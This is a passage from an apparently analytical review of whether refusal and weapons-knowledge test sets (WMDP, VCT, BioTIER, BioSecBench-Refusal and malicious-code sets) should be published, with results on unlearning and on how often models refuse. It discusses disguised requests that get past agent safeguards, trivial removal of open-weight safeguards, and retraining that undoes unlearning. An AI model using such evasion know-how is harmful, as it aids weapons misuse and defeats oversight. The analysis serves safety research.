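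In the ethics statement, Young and Moody defend using prompts alone on the grounds that the judges labelled the requests but never carried them out, so the project created no new malware, and that every prompt was already public. They still restricted access to the text. Under their plan, anyone can download the labels and the software, but researchers have to apply for the prompts, and the creators of the earlier sets can have their material removed.

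The restriction can't keep much secret, because the four source sets remain public. Young and Moody point out that researchers could rebuild the comparison set from its public source using the published labels. An application process can still deter casual copying, record who asked and make users agree to the terms.

The bank probably adds little risk of its own. Young and Moody sorted public questions into requests for programs and requests for explanations, which almost any reader could do unaided. Their labels don't show where people writing malicious software get stuck. A bank of new questions from experienced attackers would be more of a concern, even if it also contained no answers, because the questions could reveal those difficult steps.

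RMCBench, one of the four sources, also shows that it can be hard to guarantee that a dataset contains no answers. Some RMCBench tasks ask the model to complete or translate existing code, and a request to finish a malicious program may contain half of the program. A publisher therefore has to read the prompts as well as check that the dataset has no column of answers.

### How other authors justify their releases

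Most researchers in this field have published their prompts openly. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 sets of malicious-code requests and classified all of them as openly available, although *Code as a Weapon* describes two of them as restricted. They found no policy for removing material from any of the sets. They recommend that future publishers consider restricting access, especially to prompts that would lead a model to produce a complete working program.

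A few authors defend their choice explicitly. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a Kazakh test set on subjects such as self-harm and radicalisation, contains short requests without instructions or procedural detail. According to its ethics statement, the purpose is to test refusals, not to provide harmful guidance. This defence relies on how little the questions themselves contain, as well as on the absence of answers. On the baking example's scale, the prompts are closer to a theme than to a full description of a failure at step 7. Expert prompts are valuable because they do contain that detail, so the same defence doesn't apply to them.

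*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) accompanies an openly released multilingual training set of harmful prompts, versions disguised to get past a model's safeguards, similar harmless prompts, and refusals. Its stated precautions include a content warning that users must accept and a safe refusal for every harmful prompt. The refusals make the data convenient for training, but they don't make the prompts safer to read, since a reader can ignore them. The paper omits operational detail, but the prompts in the dataset are complete, so most of the risk in publishing them, if there is any, would come from the dataset. However, the harmful prompts derive from two existing public sets, which limits how much new information the dataset could reveal.

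*Beyond English and Evasion* (2026), which presents a Chinese test set covering self-harm, drug use, fraud and political satire, draws the line in a different place. Its creators supply the data to researchers who apply and accept restrictions on its use. They completely withhold the prompts that ask for specific harmful procedures, treating those questions as too hazardous to release even without answers. They still publish their full labelling guidelines, because they think other researchers can't properly challenge a safety test without knowing how its creators decided what counts as safe.

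### How far the prompts-only argument reaches

The argument succeeds against one proposal, publishing hazardous answers so that other developers can train their models. Several training methods don't require such answers, and developers who do need them can generate them in private. Leaving the answers out of a publication makes exact replication harder but doesn't prevent anyone from training a model to refuse.

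Training models to refuse with prompts alone doesn't show that the prompts are safe. The question about step 7 gives a reader who trusts the baker the same 4.3 bits of information whether it appears alone, beside a refusal or beside a rejected answer. Leaving out the answers also doesn't keep them from an attacker, who can put the prompts to the same models that developers use to generate rejected answers.

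Training a model to refuse requires prompts, but a company with its own experts can use them without publishing them. The case for publication therefore depends on how much safer it would make other developers' models.

The recent training research doesn't establish how large that benefit is. Kim and colleagues took most of their harmful prompts from general public collections, and Lee and colleagues also used an existing set. Both groups tested their models mainly on general-purpose benchmarks. Their results show that a model can learn to refuse without published answers, but not whether a model trained on simple requests will also refuse a carefully worded one from a specialist. Developers have little need for public expert prompts unless such a model fails to refuse the specialist's request, in which case expert prompts have a training value that the general sets can't replace.

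## One weapons-knowledge test published, another withheld

A refusal test measures whether a model will help with a dangerous request, and a knowledge test measures whether it could. Experts write the questions for both, so publishing either raises the same worry about what the questions reveal. Two knowledge tests make a useful comparison because Nathaniel Li, Long Phan, Lennart Justen and Dan Hendrycks worked on both. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) came out in 2024, and anyone can download its 3,668 questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) followed in April 2025, but only certain organisations can obtain its 322 questions.

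Both tests include answer keys as well as prompts. WMDP's public release contains its key, so it goes further than a release of prompts alone would.

### From threat models to questions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) complained in *The WMDP Benchmark* that existing tests of whether models could help with weapons were private, which they argued limited research on measuring and reducing the danger. Each test also covered only a few specific routes to an attack, so a low score didn't show that a model was safe in general. The researchers spent more than $200,000 on a public alternative.

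The academics and consultants who wrote the questions started from threat models, which describe how an attack would proceed, stage by stage, and what the attacker would need at each stage. For biology, the stages were choosing a threat; designing, building and testing it in a repeated cycle; and releasing it. For choosing a threat, the writers used the history of weapons programmes and published research on making pathogens more dangerous. For building, they included laboratory methods and ways of getting hold of pathogens, most of which they thought an unskilled person could already find through routine online searches. They added nothing about releasing a pandemic pathogen beyond what the historical questions contained.

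The cyber questions cover four stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and writing a program to exploit it, using the program, and keeping control of the machine. Li and colleagues consider the second stage the hardest part of many attacks. It can take years against a valuable target, but once somebody has packaged the result, much less skilled people can use it. They therefore devoted 1,242 of the 1,987 cyber questions to that stage and only 20 to gathering information. Such an imbalance can reveal experts' priorities, but Li and colleagues state this priority openly, and any security professional would already know it.

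The 408 chemistry questions run from obtaining ingredients to using a finished weapon. The remaining 1,273 are on biology.

Li and colleagues also sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The highest is directly usable information, such as instructions for producing a biological weapon. WMDP tests the level in between, which includes expert-level virology and methods for reconstructing viruses. They aimed to estimate a model's knowledge at the highest level without publishing any of that information.

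The questions in the published test cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Suppose a bakery wants to find out whether a chatbot knows its secret sourdough recipe, but can't put the recipe in a public test. It could ask how to keep a starter alive, which a baker has to learn first (a precursor), how to make a similar bread that isn't secret (a neighbour), or how one of the flours absorbs water (a component). A chatbot that gets all of these wrong probably doesn't know the recipe, but one that gets them right may or may not know it.

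In biology, for example, WMDP asks about published research on enhancing known pathogens, a precursor to designing new ones. Chemistry topics such as synthesis range from harmless to very sensitive, so WMDP uses questions near the boundary. In cyber security, it asks about components of an attack program and favors those with mainly offensive uses, because many of the others are just as useful to defenders. The paper acknowledges that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the pieces into a working plan.

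### Removing the sensitive questions

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Li and colleagues also asked specialists to flag any question they considered sensitive, and immediately dropped those flagged. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists judged each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped check the whole set against US export controls, which can cover technical information as well as goods.

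Dropping a question after a single objection makes the review strict. If each of three reviewers independently recognised a sensitive question 70% of the time, only about 3% of such questions would get past all three. The real figure is probably higher, because specialists with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The reviewers also relied on their own ideas of what was risky, so two of them could have judged the same question differently.

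A more serious weakness is that the reviewers judged the questions one at a time, although a collection can reveal priorities that no single question shows. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and they rely on the same review to address this risk. The review could have removed dangerous details, but it wasn't designed to hide the priorities that the full set of questions might reveal.

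WMDP's developers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private set, about one for every ten in the published biology test. The public set originally had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's release announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, and the later version has 489 fewer. Removing questions from a later version doesn't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so only the review before the first release could keep anything secret.

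### What the private questions were good for

Li and colleagues wanted a public test partly so that researchers could work on unlearning, which means removing certain knowledge from a trained model. If unlearning works, even a user who gets around the model's refusals can't reach that knowledge, which refusal training alone would leave in place.

Their own method, called RMU, minimises a loss with two parts:

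loss = |h(hazardous text) − c·u|² + α |h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)|²

Here h is the set of numbers that one of the model's inner layers produces as it reads a text, and h₀ is the corresponding set from a frozen copy of the original model. The direction u is random and fixed in advance, and c controls how far the method pushes h along it. The first part of the loss replaces the model's internal representation of hazardous text with something meaningless. The second part keeps its handling of ordinary text unchanged, and α sets the weight of that part.

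For the hazardous biology text, they used scientific papers, including the ones the WMDP questions were based on. They did not train on the questions and needed them only to measure the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. All the tests were multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | General knowledge |
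|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

They then gave the 122 private questions to Zephyr-7B. It scored about as well on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. A researcher could therefore have used the public questions to check whether the method had also removed the more hazardous knowledge, without seeing the private ones. This is good evidence for splitting a test this way, though it comes from one small model. With 122 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about 4 percentage points. The similar scores may also be less surprising because the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones and may draw on some of the same papers.

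The public questions don't necessarily reveal the private ones. A chatbot that can answer questions about ordinary bread can probably answer questions about sourdough too, because it was trained on many texts about baking. But someone who reads a list of questions about ordinary bread doesn't learn the sourdough recipe from it.

The unlearning had clear limits even in 2024. Zephyr-7B's score on a separate test of basic virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, so the method also removed knowledge that a student would need. Li and colleagues also took a similar model that had unlearned cyber security and retrained it on text about the subject, which restored the knowledge. They suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. RMU is therefore mainly useful to companies that keep control of their models, since anyone can retrain a model they have downloaded.

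WMDP has also become easy for strong models. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on VCT. Anyone with access to such a model could get most of the answers from it, so the published answer key is less of a hazard than it was, but the selection of questions is just as revealing as before.

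### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam-style questions miss a major part of what makes laboratory work succeed. Researchers spend much of their time working out why an experiment failed, often from a picture, using knowledge they picked up in conversation rather than from textbooks. VCT is meant to measure this troubleshooting ability. Each question describes a situation in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 of the 322 questions include an image.

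SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. They had almost six years of research experience on average. SecureBio reports that 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions, drawn from problems in their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with access to the web and discarded any they could answer.

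To compare models with people, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, then the strongest model on the test, scored 43.8% on all the questions and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had attempted. The experts scored so low partly because the correct answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus and that models are surprisingly good at it. It also noticed a few questions on which several models consistently gave answers that differed from the answer key.

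Scores have risen since. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks results on the test, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) at 48%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological content filters switched off. It scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test, and refused none of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only other model to have outscored all the virologists.

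### Who can see the questions, and why

SecureBio provides the VCT questions free to organisations with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety. Model developers, universities, other research bodies and government agencies can apply, subject to export restrictions. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by TakeOverBench, major laboratories also share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The restriction therefore keeps the questions from the general public but not from the companies whose models they test.

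SecureBio left a small portion of virology out of the test because it judged that material too hazardous. In its announcement, SecureBio doesn't cite hazard as a reason for restricting the remaining 322 questions. It stresses that the questions involve standard techniques that scientists use daily for beneficial research, and that the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is.

There are two likely reasons for the restriction. One is caution. SecureBio says that expert assistance from an AI model should be treated as dual-use, with additional oversight but with access for legitimate researchers, and the terms for VCT follow the same pattern. The other is that publication could ruin the test. If the questions and answers were on the open web, developers might accidentally include them in their training data, and a model could then score well by recalling the answers. Either reason would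 be enough, so the restriction alone doesn't prove that anyone at SecureBio considers the questions dangerous.

Subject matter doesn't explain why one test was published and the other withheld. Li and colleagues published more than a thousand biology questions from WMDP's middle level of hazard, which includes expert-level virology. If VCT's questions are more hazardous than WMDP's, it must be because of the kind of question. Nearly all of VCT's questions test the ability to troubleshoot experiments. Li and colleagues say that some of their biology questions do too, so the difference is one of degree.

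### Why a question about a failure can disclose more

A factual question about baking might be which sugar yeast consumes first. A reader learns from it that yeast prefers one sugar to another, which any textbook on fermentation would mention. A troubleshooting question might be why a dough collapses at step 7 in a cold kitchen. If the question also describes how the baker mixed the dough and mentions that it rose normally, the reader learns how far such an attempt usually gets, what the failure looks like and what the baker had done beforehand.

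A description of the symptoms is especially useful to someone who is already stuck. A baker whose dough has just collapsed can check whether it has the same problem as the dough in the question. A photograph makes the comparison easier, and about two thirds of VCT's questions have one.

Multiple-choice questions disclose still more, because the options include the correct answer. Suppose a reader can think of 32 possible causes of the collapse and considers them equally likely. A question with four options reduces these to four, a gain of log2(32/4) = 3 bits. The answer key adds only 2 more, so a publisher who removed the key but kept the options would still disclose more than half of the information. VCT's questions work with or without options, so a cautious publisher could omit the options.

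SecureBio looked for problems that matter in laboratory work and that people can't solve by searching the web. These criteria make sense for a test, but they also describe the information that Lewis and colleagues consider most risky to share, because it adds to what an attacker can already find. SecureBio says the test covers the problems on which virologists think people are "most likely to fail without experienced guidance", which makes it very nearly a list of bottlenecks.

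Still, the list is less useful to an attacker than this suggests. The bottlenecks are in common techniques rather than specific to a weapon, and a reader would have to know which of them a particular project involved. Virologists scored only 22.1% on questions from their own field, so even an expert who reads a question usually doesn't find the answer that the writers agreed on. An attacker could ask a model instead, but it would be right about half the time at best, and the attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct.

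Models may also make a secret list less valuable. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5 and judged that the model usually withheld practical details. But they thought it might help experienced people by identifying "research chokepoints". If a user can learn from a model where a project is likely to fail, they have less to gain from stealing a list of questions about it. An expert's list would probably still be more reliable, particularly for problems that nobody has written down.

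### A trial with 153 novices

All of this assumes that knowing about a difficulty helps people overcome it. If they lack hands-on practice instead, a list of difficulties won't help them much. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the randomised trial that Marshall and colleagues cite, and its details are the best evidence available on this point.

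The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt a task as often as they liked.

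The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials that nobody could combine into anything dangerous. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

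The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). More of the participants with AI models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was just short of statistically significant. They also grew them about six days sooner.

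These results count against the simplest argument from VCT scores. AI Frontiers had claimed that publicly available models with a virologist's skills raise the risk from biological weapons "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people could use them. The participants in this trial had access to o3, the model that outscored 94% of virologists on VCT, but it didn't give them a virologist's skills.

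The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, however. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With so few successes in either group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggested that AI models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate than the internet group at 21 of them.

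### Skill, knowledge or the right question

Some of the evidence suggests that a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing somebody do it. Heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

But skill can't have been the only obstacle. Growing cells was supposed to depend on skills people learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Assembling DNA was much harder, and bad information was often the problem. The models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often.

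Hong and colleagues offer another explanation. Experts wrote the questions in tests such as VCT, using technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognize a wrong answer. If this is right, a high score reflects how well a model answers expert questions that a novice may never ask. Publishing a set of expert questions would then supply part of what the novices in the trial were missing.

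Nobody in the trial received such a set, so this remains a hypothesis. Hong and colleagues could test it by repeating the experiment with a third group given both the models and a list of experts' questions about the same harmless tasks. If that group did no better than the group given only the models, the case for withholding troubleshooting questions from novices would be much weaker.

There is some reason to expect only a small effect. VCT draws on problems that trained virologists meet in their own work, whereas many of the novices were struggling with earlier decisions, such as what to order. The specialists Hong and colleagues consulted also underestimated how difficult novices would find the work. A list of problems that experts find hard may therefore be a poor guide to where beginners get stuck. But a model that helps beginners through the early steps brings more of them to the point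 where an expert's question would be relevant.

Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques, so the trial did not test the partly trained people who most concern advocates of withholding. They would be better than novices at using both an expert's question and a model's answer. The models have also improved since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

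Hong and colleagues also had to decide whether to publish. Their paper shows how many novices dropped out at each step of four tasks that model the making of a virus. These data identify bottlenecks through observation, whereas VCT relies on experts' memories. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. However, the paper describes the steps only broadly, without the detailed accounts of failed experiments found in VCT questions.

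## Refusal tests whose prompts are kept private

WMDP and VCT both have answer keys, so it is hard to tell how much of the worry about them concerns the questions themselves. BioTIER, the refusal test that SecureBio announced in July 2026, has no answer key, but SecureBio still restricts access to it. This makes it the clearest case of an organisation controlling access to questions alone.

### Three sets of prompts

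Marshall and colleagues sorted BioTIER's 542 prompts into three sets according to who should get an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Themes | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | 17 | Nobody, except researchers checking that a developer has removed the knowledge from a model |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | 12 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
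| Related Biology | 144 | 24 | Everyone |

The first two sets make up the 398 prompts that a model should refuse when an ordinary user sends them. Ten of the 24 harmless themes border on harmful ones. Their general questions about subjects such as epidemics and vaccines test whether a model can distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless question about an alarming subject.

After the 15 specialists wrote the prompts, other experts reviewed each one in three rounds and kept only those they agreed on. Marshall and colleagues then used two of Google's Gemini models to score every approved prompt for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill it implied. Where this analysis showed gaps, the specialists wrote more prompts, which went through the same review.

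Filling gaps affects how much the list reveals. In the baking example, a list with one question about every step doesn't show which steps fail, and BioTIER partly resembles such a list. Of the 398 restricted prompts, 174 concern organisms and toxins on official lists such as the Select Agent list. They name 63 agents, and 48 have exactly two prompts each, which looks more like a quota than a ranking. The other 15 have between three and 11, but the three with the most are already notorious. These counts therefore reveal little about which agents worry experts.

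The prompts could still reveal a great deal, because many describe a person's circumstances and how far they have got. Each prompt in the full dataset also has labels for its theme, the agent involved and the estimated skill of the person asking. Developers can use these labels to set different rules for different users, but someone who intends harm could use them to find the expert-level questions on one subject in a few seconds.

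### What SecureBio prints and what it hides

Marshall and colleagues publish the name and a short description of every theme, the number of prompts about each listed agent, and nine complete prompts, three from each set. SecureBio also publicly tracks models' scores, which it displays with its other results on a dashboard covering more than three years of models.

The full set is available only on request. Marshall and colleagues offer their data to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can apply. The first description is narrower. Taken literally, it could exclude a new developer with no safety record, whose model might most need testing.

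At least one developer outside SecureBio's study has used the whole set. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 62.9% of the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Keeping the prompts private didn't prevent an independent measurement, though readers of the report can't see which dangerous prompts Beam answered.

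SecureBio's testing also spreads the prompts. Sending 542 prompts ten times to each of 52 models takes about 282,000 queries, and any company that runs a model on its servers receives the text. Several companies may therefore hold most of BioTIER in their logs without applying for it. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that developers with access could train on the prompts, and they have withheld some to detect this. A model that refused the shared prompts much more often than the withheld ones would probably have been trained on the shared ones.

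Publishing the theme descriptions fits the test's purpose. Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum standard for what every model should refuse, and developers can't adopt a standard they haven't seen. Governments published their lists of dangerous agents for the same reason. But BioTIER has 29 themes that models should refuse, compared with the Fink report's seven classes, and some of the descriptions combine several technical concerns in one line. A reader can learn more about how experts divide up the danger from these descriptions than from the official categories.

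Marshall and colleagues also report test results sensibly, naming the themes where every model refused some prompts but using codes for the themes where strict models failed. One of these coded themes accounts for more than two fifths of the restricted prompts that each of the four strictest models answered. Naming it would show readers which topic to ask those models about.

Hiding the name hinders only attackers who want the better answers that a stricter model might give. Others can use DeepSeek-V3.1, which answers nearly everything, without knowing a stricter model's weak spot. SecureBio says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind the best closed ones in capability, so the advantage of secrecy may not last long. But hiding the name has little downside, because SecureBio can tell developers about the gap in private.

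The nine sample prompts are harder to reconcile with the rest. Six of them come from the restricted sets, and Marshall and colleagues print them in full, with their labels. One is a short question a beginner could ask, but others include the kind of experimental background that makes expert prompts revealing. Either these six should have been withheld or redacted, or they are safe to publish and others probably are too.

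Publishing six of the 398 prompts may be defensible. Six prompts reveal almost nothing about the priorities of the whole list, and the reviewers could have picked ones they thought individually harmless. Readers also need some examples to judge whether the test is any good. However, Marshall and colleagues don't say how they chose the samples, so a reader can't tell whether they checked each prompt for hazards or just wanted a varied selection.

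Hazard doesn't explain withholding the harmless prompts well either. Marshall and colleagues say that everybody should have free access to the knowledge these 144 prompts cover, yet the access terms make no exception for them. Protecting the test from cheating would explain this better, since a developer could hide a serious over-refusal problem by training a model to answer those prompts. Marshall and colleagues cite safety as their reason for hiding the one theme name but give no reason for withholding the full set. As with VCT, the restriction could come from concern about the questions, the test's integrity, or both.

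### What the 52 models did

Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times. If the company's filter blocked a request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for, and the votes were unanimous about 96% of the time. Partial answers counted as answers, but general information that avoided the request counted as a refusal.

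The models correctly refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous prompts. Eight versions of Anthropic's larger Claude models refused more than 90%, while all three Mistral models refused about 10% or less. The strictest open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and the strictest models' mistaken refusals were concentrated in the themes close to the boundary.

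The scores also changed quickly. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested in May, using the same prompts and grading. The table shows the share of dangerous prompts each model refused.

| Model | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

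Google seems to have added a filter between May and July, since none of Gemini's refusals in May came from a block outside the model and almost all of them did in July. The four models' scores on the harmless prompts moved by no more than about 2 percentage points. Because refusal behavior can change this quickly, frequent retesting is useful, but it works only if developers haven't trained their models on the questions in the meantime. This is a practical reason to keep the prompts private even if none of them is hazardous.

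The most important result for the question of publication is that trying several models yielded only nine more answers than using the most permissive one alone. That model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388. The other 46 models answered none of the remaining ten.

For these totals, Marshall and colleagues counted a prompt as answered if the model refused it in six or fewer of ten attempts, so a model could refuse more often than not and still count as answering. Every model refused each of the ten remaining prompts at least seven times. Every model refused all ten times for only four prompts, so a user could have gotten some kind of answer to 394 of the 398 by asking the models repeatedly.

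Marshall and colleagues didn't score the answers for accuracy or usefulness, so the totals show only how often models tried to answer. They plan to grade answers in a later version of the test.

### Two readings of the same number

The 379 answers may make the questions more dangerous. If anyone can get an answer from a free model, knowledge of what to ask is scarcer than the answers, and the specialists supplied that knowledge. But the answers may also be evidence that a list of questions adds little, because so much dangerous information is already available. Someone with a model that answers everything can ask it what usually goes wrong, then ask how to fix it.

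A simple formula helps to show where these readings differ. Let q be the chance that a reader would have thought of the right question anyway, a the chance that asking it produces a correct and usable answer, and s the chance that the reader can then carry out the advice. Without the list, the reader succeeds with probability q × a × s. With the list, assuming the reader can find the relevant question in it, the probability is a × s. The list therefore adds

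(1 − q) × a × s

Suppose a home baker has a 20% chance of thinking to ask about step 7 and a 50% chance of carrying out the remedy once they know it. Publishing the question raises the baker's chance of success by 4 percentage points if the chatbot answers correctly 10% of the time, and by 36 points if it answers correctly 90% of the time. Publication therefore helps the baker nine times as much with the more accurate chatbot, as the first reading predicts.

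The second reading corresponds to a case where the baker had a 95% chance of thinking of the question unaided. Publication then adds only about 2 percentage points, even with the better chatbot. Both readings are consistent with permissive models answering almost everything. They differ mainly on how likely someone is to think of the question unaided.

BioTIER's results set an upper limit on a, since a model can't correctly answer a question it refuses, but they give no information about q. The limit may also be far above the true value of a. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) graded five models' answers to a different set of biomedical prompts. Depending on the model, between 9.2% and 64.0% of answers contained specific technical detail, but fewer than 6% of any model's answers set out a complete procedure.

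There is better evidence that access to answers would be hard to prevent. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes her team's tests of open-weight models, which were about as capable as the leading closed ones. She says removing the open-weight models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". People could therefore get answers from such models even if every developer had trained its models to refuse.

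Guerra also emphasises that getting information from a model is only one small step. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. In the formula, this means s is small for most people. A small s reduces the harm from both the questions and the answers, so it can't justify publishing the questions while worrying about the answers.

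The value of q probably varies a great deal within BioTIER. The specialists wrote some prompts in a beginner's voice, and many beginners could presumably have written the same ones. For those prompts, q is close to 1 and the second reading is right. The first reading is more convincing for prompts that depend on laboratory experience, especially if the reader has some training and s is not tiny. SecureBio already labels each prompt by skill, so it could review the beginner-level ones for release separately. Some might still draw attention to a dangerous idea, but few would reveal a bottleneck.

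Researchers could also estimate q directly with a harmless project. They could ask people with different amounts of training, helped by a permissive model, to list the questions they would need to answer to carry it out, and compare those lists with one written by experts. If the lists largely matched, hazard would be little reason to keep expert questions secret. If the experts' list contained many questions that nobody else thought of, the first reading would have the support it currently lacks.

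Developers of permissive models have the most to gain from better refusal data, and a public set would be the easiest way to give it to them. But Guerra's finding suggests that training an open-weight model to refuse would stop casual users more than capable attackers, who could remove the refusals. SecureBio itself says that the strongest safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive models are freely available. So the evidence that answers are easy to get also weakens the claim that sharing refusal prompts would make the public much safer.

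### A harmless request with a hazardous file

BioTIER contains only text. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), another test from July 2026, much of the danger is in files that accompany the text. *BioSecBench-Refusal* tested AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using software tools. The work came from two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, and 14 specialists wrote the 107 tasks.

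Sixty-one of the tasks, called Routine, are analyses adapted from published research. They often mention toxins or viruses but have a legitimate purpose. The other 46, called Red-Team, are invented requests that look like ordinary laboratory work but conceal a hazard. An agent can usually detect the hazard only by examining the attached data, such as a genetic sequence or protein structure.

In a baking version, a user might ask a chatbot to adjust the quantities in an attached recipe for a larger oven. Bakers often make such requests, and a reader who saw only the request would learn nothing about the secret sourdough. But if the attached file is the secret recipe, the chatbot should refuse, because the file contains the information the bakery wants to protect.

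Such requests can contain hazardous information even without an answer key, as can the RMCBench tasks that may include part of a malicious program. In Bostrom's terms, the file would be a data hazard, whereas an expert's choice of question is mainly an attention hazard. Publishing the wording without the file would usually be safe, but it would be useless as a test because nobody could check whether an agent finds the hazard in the file.

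The Red-Team tasks carry a further risk because they are disguised requests, and many of the disguises work. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools, and these combinations refused between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks. Somebody who read the full collection alongside the results could learn how to get requests past a safeguard on any subject, not only those the tasks cover.

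The filters also distinguished poorly between the two kinds of task. The refusal rate on Routine tasks ran from 7% to 74%, and nearly every combination refused them more often than the Red-Team ones. Most refusals came from a company's filter before the model had started to reason. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. The refusal rates for the two kinds of task were so closely correlated (0.91) that Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were mostly reacting to words.

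### An appeal to accepted practice

Wintermute and colleagues published the wording and a description of two of the 107 tasks, one of each kind. They explain the restriction on the rest in one sentence, calling it "consistent with accepted biosecurity research practice". They don't cite a source for this practice or describe what it requires.

Three groups that considered biosecurity reached different conclusions about whether to release their biology tests. Li and colleagues released more than a thousand biology questions in WMDP, and *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is an open test of 141 prompts. SecureBio restricted access to VCT and BioTIER.

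The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that anyone reporting a benchmark result include one example question and redact potentially hazardous details, such as the name of the virus. This written norm doesn't settle who should have access to the whole test.

Wintermute and colleagues come close to following this norm. Their public Red-Team example uses ordinary wording, and the description of the public release mentions prompts and metadata but no attached data files. Marshall and colleagues follow it less closely, since the pathogen is named in several of the restricted BioTIER prompts they print as samples.

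Accepted practice is also a weak explanation for withholding the Routine tasks. Each one cites a published study in which the analysis would have been relevant. Wintermute and colleagues remark that refusing these tasks is stricter than the safeguards of the journals that published the work. If the journals were right to print the methods, a task based on one of them shouldn't usually need protection. The selection could add some risk, since 14 specialists picked out 61 analyses with some potential for misuse, but the paper doesn't make that argument.

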